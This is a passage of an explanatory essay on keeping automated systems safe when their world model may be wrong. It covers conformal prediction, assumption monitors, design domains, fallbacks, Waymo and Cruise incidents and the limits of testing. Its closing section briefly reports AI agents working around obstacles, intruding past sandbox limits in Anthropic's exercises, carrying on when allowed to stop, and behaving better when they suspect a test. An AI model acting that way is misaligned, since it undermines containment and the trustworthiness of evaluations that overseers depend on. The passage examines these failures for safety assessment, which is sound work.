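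Suppose a model predicts how long a delivery trip will take. Its developers test it on nine past trips that they did not use to fit it, and its errors, in order of size, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 12 minutes. The model then predicts 30 minutes for a tenth trip. If the ten trips are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, the tenth error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of being the largest. It therefore has a 90% probability of being no more than 12 minutes, which gives a prediction set of 18 to 42 minutes.

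With n trips set aside and a permitted miss rate of α, the developers use the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a miss rate of 20%, k is 8, the error is 9 minutes, and the set runs from 21 to 39 minutes. The argument doesn't require a good model or any particular pattern of errors, though a bad model produces wider sets.

However, the promised rate is an average, and *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) points out that it does not apply to the specific case one is about to predict. If one trip in ten is in heavy rain, the sets could contain the true time on every dry trip and miss it on every rainy one. *A Gentle Introduction* reports that no useful method can promise the rate for each individual case without assumptions about the distribution.

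For a classifier, the prediction is a set of labels instead of a range of minutes. If an insect's species isn't among the classifier's labels, the set cannot contain the right one.

The guarantee also fails if the new trips are not exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose roadworks double every error. The tenth error is then within 12 minutes only if it would have been within 6 minutes without the roadworks. Six minutes is the sixth smallest of the nine earlier errors, so the chance of this is about 60%. The driver still sees a range of 24 minutes.

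*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) reports failures like this in forecasts of share price volatility. Prediction sets designed to contain the true value 90% of the time did so much less often for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The failure was not universal, since the paper shows only four of 12 stocks, chosen because the failure was clear in them.

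### A promise about the long run

To cope with such changes, Gibbs and Candès adjust the sets after every outcome. Let α be the miss rate we want and α_t the setting used for case t, where a lower setting gives a wider set. Let err_t be 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it. Then

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

The step size γ controls how fast the sets change. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values in the paper's experiments, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so one miss cancels nine successes. Over periods of about two years, this method stayed close to the 90% target for all 12 stocks.

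Whatever the data do, the average miss rate over T cases differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the first setting. If it is 0.1, the limit after 1,000 cases is 0.905/5, or about 18 percentage points, so the theorem still allows 28% of the sets to be wrong. After 10,000 cases the limit is below two points.

The proof relies on repeated misses eventually pushing the setting below zero, at which point the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss. Starting from 0.1, the setting takes 23 misses in a row to fall below zero. Someone who had to act on those 23 predictions would get no benefit from the accurate ones that later restored the average. A useless program could meet the target exactly by giving a set of every possible answer nine days out of ten and an empty set on the tenth.

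The method also requires the correct answer soon after each prediction. Share prices are available the next day, but a hospital may never learn whether a patient it treated would otherwise have fallen ill.

Later versions react faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a bound for shorter periods without several unrealistic assumptions that an earlier result needed, such as knowing the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a method that also corrects the record of past errors as the model changes, and keeps the same long-run guarantee. An average over a shorter period is more useful, but it still doesn't identify which cases will be wrong.

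### Monitoring stated assumptions

Designers can write down the conditions that safety depends on and check them while the system runs, instead of looking for anything unusual. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) proposes a systematic way to do this. Given a safety requirement, designers look for a set of assumptions about the environment under which the system meets the requirement, and which the system can check quickly as it runs. Ideally, these assumptions restrict the environment as little as possible and can be understood by a person, so that the system can explain why it may no longer be safe.

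Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from every other object. We can make it concrete with a car that follows another, both at 20 metres per second, and must never get closer than 2 metres. Suppose it takes half a second to react and can then slow by 6 metres per second every second, while the car ahead can slow by at most 8. The gap it needs is

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) − 20²/(2 × 8) + 2 ≈ 20.3 metres

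The terms in the safe following distance are the distance the car covers while reacting, its own braking distance, the braking distance of the car ahead, and a margin. The assumptions include both cars' speeds and braking rates, and that there is nothing between them.

The car can measure the gap and the speeds continuously, but braking rates are harder to measure. If worn brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs a gap of 37 metres, and at 20.3 metres it would hit the car ahead in an emergency stop. The fault may not show until the car brakes hard. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry, it stops faster than any brakes could stop it, and the monitor detects the broken assumption too late.

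Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that designers may have to accept more restrictive assumptions than necessary, because the least restrictive ones may be impossible to check in time. In 2017 they had shown the approach to be feasible only in simple cases. They also doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic, and a monitor can't check unstated assumptions.

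Könighofer and colleagues survey related methods, including "shields", programs that block an agent's unsafe actions. A shield needs a model of everything in the environment that affects safety, so it inherits any error in that model. One method in the survey addresses this by also monitoring whether the world behaves as the safety proof assumed.

Even an incomplete list of assumptions can be worth checking. Anthropic's security exercises relied on the models having no internet access. A small program inside the exercise that regularly tried to contact an outside website would probably have exposed the open connection before any model used it.

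### The cost of false alarms

The usual threshold for detecting unfamiliar inputs accepts 95% of familiar ones and flags the other 5%. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In a million images, the detector raises 49,950 false alarms. Even if it catches all 1,000 unfamiliar images, only about 2% of its alarms are correct. If it misses 65% of them, as on the hardest set, only 0.7% are correct.

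A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more unfamiliar inputs. Even a detector that caught every unfamiliar image would have to limit false alarms to about one in 1,000 familiar images for half of its alarms to be right. At that rate, a car that processes ten images a second would still get a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, though the alarms would probably come in clusters.

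Measures to limit false alarms can make a system less safe, as the braking delay in Uber's test car did, or less useful, as muting the sepsis alerts in Boston did. Those systems detected hazards and disease rather than failed assumptions, but the people and software that respond to either kind of alarm face the same problem.

False alarms are also a problem during design. Seshia and colleagues warn that a traffic model loose enough to include everything that might happen would produce too many spurious bug reports for verification to be useful.

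### Whether some failure always escapes

Every method for detecting failed assumptions makes assumptions of its own. A distance score depends on the network representing unfamiliar inputs differently from familiar ones, conformal prediction assumes exchangeable cases, and a monitor depends on working sensors and an adequate list of conditions to check. A second detector could check the first one's assumptions, but it would need a third to check its own. According to the regress argument, this sequence never ends, so some failure will always go undetected.

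The conclusion is probably right for uncontrolled environments. The learnability results rule out a universal detector of unfamiliar inputs, and the experiment with ImageNet's mistakes shows how much a detector's success can depend on someone knowing in advance what to look for. But the argument doesn't establish how often failures will go undetected or how much harm they will do, so it is not a reason to do without detectors.

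A detector can also rest on weaker assumptions than the system it checks. Exchangeability is weaker than the assumption that a model is correct, and the adaptive rule needs no assumption about how the data change. Weaker assumptions usually lead to a weaker conclusion, which for the adaptive rule is only about a long-run average.

A monitor can also help if its assumptions are merely different from those of the system it checks. The software in Tempe had labels for both pedestrians and bicycles, so a score for unfamiliar objects might not have flagged a woman pushing a bicycle. A monitor that compared each predicted position with the next measured one could have detected that an object assumed to be stationary was moving, even if its label was wrong. It would still need accurate position measurements, which a false radar reflection can spoil.

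A second detector helps little if it misses the same failures as the first, and it adds false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of normal cases and either one can raise the alarm, the combined false-alarm rate can be as high as 10%. Developers can measure that rate on ordinary data. To measure how often both detectors miss the same failure, they need examples of failures, and most of those they can collect are of kinds they already know about.

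## Acting safely when the model of the world may be wrong

Detectors will miss some failed assumptions, so engineers also need ways to keep a system safe when its model has an undetected error. They can change the environment to fit the model, choose actions that work tolerably well under many models, prepare a fallback, or use argument and testing to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Making the environment fit the model

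Many factory robots work inside fences. A robot arm with no model of people is safe as long as nobody is within its reach, and the fence keeps people out. Opening the gate could let somebody in, so a switch on it cuts the power. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call this approach constraining the world to reflect the model. In a related method, nuclear engineers keep a plant within set limits on pressure, temperature and flow, so they don't have to sense the core in detail.

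A company can't control a city's streets, but it can limit where and when its cars drive. An operational design domain specifies those limits. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid quote the standard definition, which includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of certain road features. The developer writes the domain, and in California must also declare the domain when applying for a permit to run driverless cars. The state can restrict the permit.

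A self-driving car can easily use its map and clock to check that it is in the right district at the right hour, but detecting that a familiar road has flooded is harder. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo slowed down for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road but drove into it. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, and then recalled 3,791 cars, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

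Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June because some could enter closed freeway work zones, which had happened at least 13 times. Some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a repair.

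Both times, the company's first response was to narrow the domain. This is quick, and it works even if the software gets no better at recognising water or traffic cones. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because freeways are on the map, but avoiding flooded roads still depends on somebody predicting or detecting the flood.

The freeway problem may have come back. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November after three cars drove into construction zones, and that Waymo then filed another recall over closed lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) gives a larger number of cars than the 3,871 in a report The Machine Record cites, so the details are uncertain. If these accounts are right, the cars had presumably returned to freeways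 before Waymo solved the problem.

Ryan and McDermid have a more basic objection to operational design domains. Engineers list conditions such as fog, rain and road layout because these matter to people. A neural network receives arrays of numbers and may have trouble with different things. Their example is a painting on a building that an object detector labelled as a bus. A street beside that building on a clear day would satisfy almost any written domain. Ryan and McDermid therefore want engineers to test which conditions the trained network can handle, and then add safeguards for the gaps. They admit they don't know how feasible this is, and retraining the network could move the gaps.

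The X-ray networks described earlier are better evidence of the problem than one misread painting, which doesn't show how common it is. No radiologist would think to list the style of a metal marker among the conditions for using a pneumonia detector. A domain protects people only if it includes the conditions that affect the software's output, and if a person or a monitoring system detects when they no longer hold.

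### Choosing actions that do tolerably under many models

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation applies the worst-case rule used with credal sets, and minimises the highest average loss over a set U of distributions:

min_θ max_{Q ∈ U} E_{(x, y) ~ Q} L(f_θ(x), y)

Designers often let U contain every distribution within a distance ρ of the distribution P of the training data:

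U = {Q : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ}

Suppose a delivery robot has to choose a speed for each trip, weighing lost time against the expected damage from skidding. In the training data, 10% of trips were on wet ground.

| Speed | Cost when dry | Cost when wet | Average at 10% wet | Worst average, 0–30% wet | Worst average, any share wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 20 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 20 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8 |
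| Slow | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |

Ordinary optimisation gives the fast speed. If the designer allows for up to 30% wet trips, the robust choice is the medium speed, and if any share is possible, it is the slow speed. The medium speed costs about 16% more than the fast one if wet trips stay at 10%, but about 30% less if they rise to 30%. The slow speed costs about 58% more than the fast one if wet trips stay at 10%.

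The result therefore depends on how the designer chooses the set. With KL divergence as the distance, a radius ρ of about 0.15 gives the range from 0 to 30%. A designer can set the radius to cover sampling error, but the range then narrows as the robot makes more trips. If ten of 100 trips were wet, a 95% interval for the wet share runs from roughly 5% to 18%. With the same share over 10,000 trips, it runs from about 9.4% to 10.6%. The narrower range is right if the climate and the route stay the same, but it doesn't protect against a move to a rainier city. To cover such a move, the designer could base the radius on how much the wet share varies between cities where the robot has already worked.

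The type of distance also matters. With KL divergence, the set contains no distribution that includes icy ground, because the training data contain no ice and the divergence would be infinite. The Wasserstein distance, another common measure, depends on how far cases would have to move to turn one distribution into another. With this distance, the set can contain distributions with new inputs close to those in the data, though ice may not be close to any of them.

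The evidence on trained networks is mixed. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimised the loss on the worst of several known groups, such as photographs of waterbirds on land. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, and average accuracy stayed high. But the method needed extra constraints on the networks, because a large network can otherwise fit every training example perfectly, which leaves no worst group to improve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested methods on domains that were absent from training. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as methods designed to handle new domains, including the worst-group method. Robust optimisation seems most useful when designers know which groups or conditions might become more common.

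### Falling back

A system that can't continue its task can switch to a simpler one. When a trip should not continue, an automated car's fallback aims to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop in its lane or pull over. Stopping in the lane requires less knowledge of the surroundings, but the car can block an ambulance, as a Waymo did during the December 2025 power cut. Pulling over clears the lane but is safe only if nothing is in the way.

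A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, made the wrong choice in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked too late, hit her at nearly 19 mph and stopped with her underneath. Cruise and General Motors commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

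The software wrongly classified the collision as an impact from the side. Its programmed response was to pull over, so the car set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped after detecting a problem with its wheels, but the software still had not recognised that she was there. A side camera had recorded her legs throughout, and the software had detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

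Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped in a similar situation. It estimated that, without the change, a comparable accident could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about five million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of driving that far without such an accident is between 61% and 95%, so road experience alone would probably not have revealed the defect.

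California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) think Cruise's poor initial response probably contributed to the harsh reaction.

The Cruise fallback relied on the same perception that had just failed. A rule to stay still after any collision until a person has checked would not have depended on identifying which side of the car was hit, but it would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a harmless bump. More generally, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend supervising AI components with simple, well-understood "guards". They acknowledge, however, that a guard for a self-driving car usually needs AI to perceive the road, so it may share the weakness it is meant to cover. Every fallback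 assumes that a safe action is available and that the system has enough information to choose it.

### Arguing that a system is safe

Older safety standards for car electronics deal mainly with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, as when a manhole cover produces a false radar reflection. It also covers foreseeable misuse. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. No search can show that none are left, so they must eventually argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

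UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision, lists topics that such an argument has to address. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment, but does not prescribe a test or a pass mark. It also calls for developers to keep measuring whether the claims remain true once the system is in use. If a safety case claims that the cars do not enter closed work zones, each entry is evidence against that claim, even if nobody gets hurt.

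Assumptions about the environment are usually the weak point. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby report that the failures behind modern aircraft accidents were in safety requirements that overlooked a hazard, and that no accident came from a failure to check a system against its requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for instance, the engineers had not dealt with the possibility that a single sensor would give a false reading.

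People can write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

### What a record without failures proves

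Developers support a safety case partly with tests, and it is easy to overestimate what a clean test shows. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a system fails with a small probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is about e^(-np), which equals 5% when np is about 3. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If a car crosses 1,000 dark junctions without an error, the limit is 0.3%, or one error in about 330 crossings.

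Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars kill no more often, developers would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds if they are, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so a limit on the injury rate takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

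Aviation's targets are stricter still. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby give a maximum of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing 1,000 aircraft for a century would not be enough to demonstrate this. They add that if all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n is only about even. Engineers who already have strong grounds to think that a design contains no serious faults can expect about 10n more hours without failure. Those grounds come from understanding how the system works, and we largely lack that understanding for neural networks.

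The rule of three also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Developers often change the software, which may change the rate, and so can new streets, new weather or more robotaxis on the road. Suppose 5% of future miles are on freeways, where a system fails 100 times as often as on the streets where it was tested. Its overall failure rate will then be about six times its rate on those streets, and more test miles there would not reveal the difference.

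### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas, far enough for a serious comparison with people. On its safety page, Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from its published differences.

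| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury, one vehicle hit another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

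These figures include all such crashes, whoever was at fault. The company chose the method, but its researchers have published it in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the data.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, paid for a separate study. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes reported to the federal government and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure means little because Waymo had only two crashes there.

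Waymo compares favourably with human drivers on both benchmarks, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on which one is used. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported injury crashes, which raises its benchmark by about 47%. It also gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. The dense streets of central San Francisco probably explain much of the remaining gap.

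Critics also question the comparison with the average driver, because that average includes drunk and distracted people. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the results mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking, since many human drivers have old cars. Waymo cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than even recent human-driven models. Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since nearly half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, though this can't explain the fall in crashes that deployed an airbag.

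Both comparisons cover only ordinary streets, not freeways, so they give no information about the closed freeway lanes behind the June recall. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also say the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026).

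Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Although the Waymo was not at fault, counting this death raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n and the distance needed to about 435 million miles. The total also combines many software versions, because separating them would leave too few miles for each.

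Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Besides its recalls for floods, work zones and towed vehicles, Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 because they could hit chains and gates across a road, and about 3,000 in December 2025 because they could drive past stopped school buses. If a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting a child, the trip is recorded as miles driven without a crash. According to Infobae, Philip Koopman argues that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down such unusual cases and the traffic jams the cars cause.

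These objections limit what the record shows, but it still shows that a system whose model omits many things can injure far fewer people than human drivers do, if its operators choose its surroundings carefully and correct it often. The Tempe crash alone would suggest otherwise. But the record covers only particular cities and streets, so each expansion into a new kind of driving needs its own evidence.

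### Agents without a narrow domain

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the risks of general-purpose AI models are intractable to evaluate because nobody has defined the conditions the models are meant to work in, and proposes writing operational design domains for them too. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* similarly argues that whoever builds an application has to analyse the hazards, because the model's developer usually doesn't know where people will use it. The US aviation regulator follows the same principle, certifying aircraft, engines and propellers but not software by itself.

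This suggests defining a domain for each use of a model instead of one for the model itself. A company can restrict a coding agent to a copy of one project, a short list of tools and no internet connection. These limits work like the fence around a factory robot, and somebody has to check them, as the open connection in Anthropic's security exercises shows. Unlike a robot arm, an agent may also search for a way around an obstacle. Tighter limits also make an agent less useful, so customers will press for looser ones, just as robotaxi passengers want to take the freeway to the airport.

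Worst-case optimisation carries over less well, because nobody can write down a plausible set of distributions for every task a user might request. A cruder precaution is still possible, such as requiring an agent to get a person's approval for actions it can't undo, however confident it is.

Pausing is often an easier fallback for a software agent than for a car, since an agent that stops to ask a question doesn't block a road. Stopping halfway through moving a database is an exception. The fallback also helps only if the agent uses it, and Anthropic's research model often carried on even when it had permission to stop.

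By the rule of three, an agent's failure rate could still be 0.3% after 1,000 test runs without a failure. If people use the agent 100,000 times a day, that would mean 300 failures a day. If one run in 20,000 goes badly wrong, roughly the rate of intrusions that Anthropic found in its exercises, 1,000 test runs have a 95% chance of including no such failure. These figures also assume that the test runs are a fair sample of real use, which they aren't if the agent behaves better when it suspects a test.

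An agent that keeps learning while people use it is harder still to assess, because its failure rate can change after every test. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, states that developers would have to show that every possible change in such a system's behaviour is safe. It describes this as infeasible in most cases, and so mostly covers systems that stop learning before deployment.
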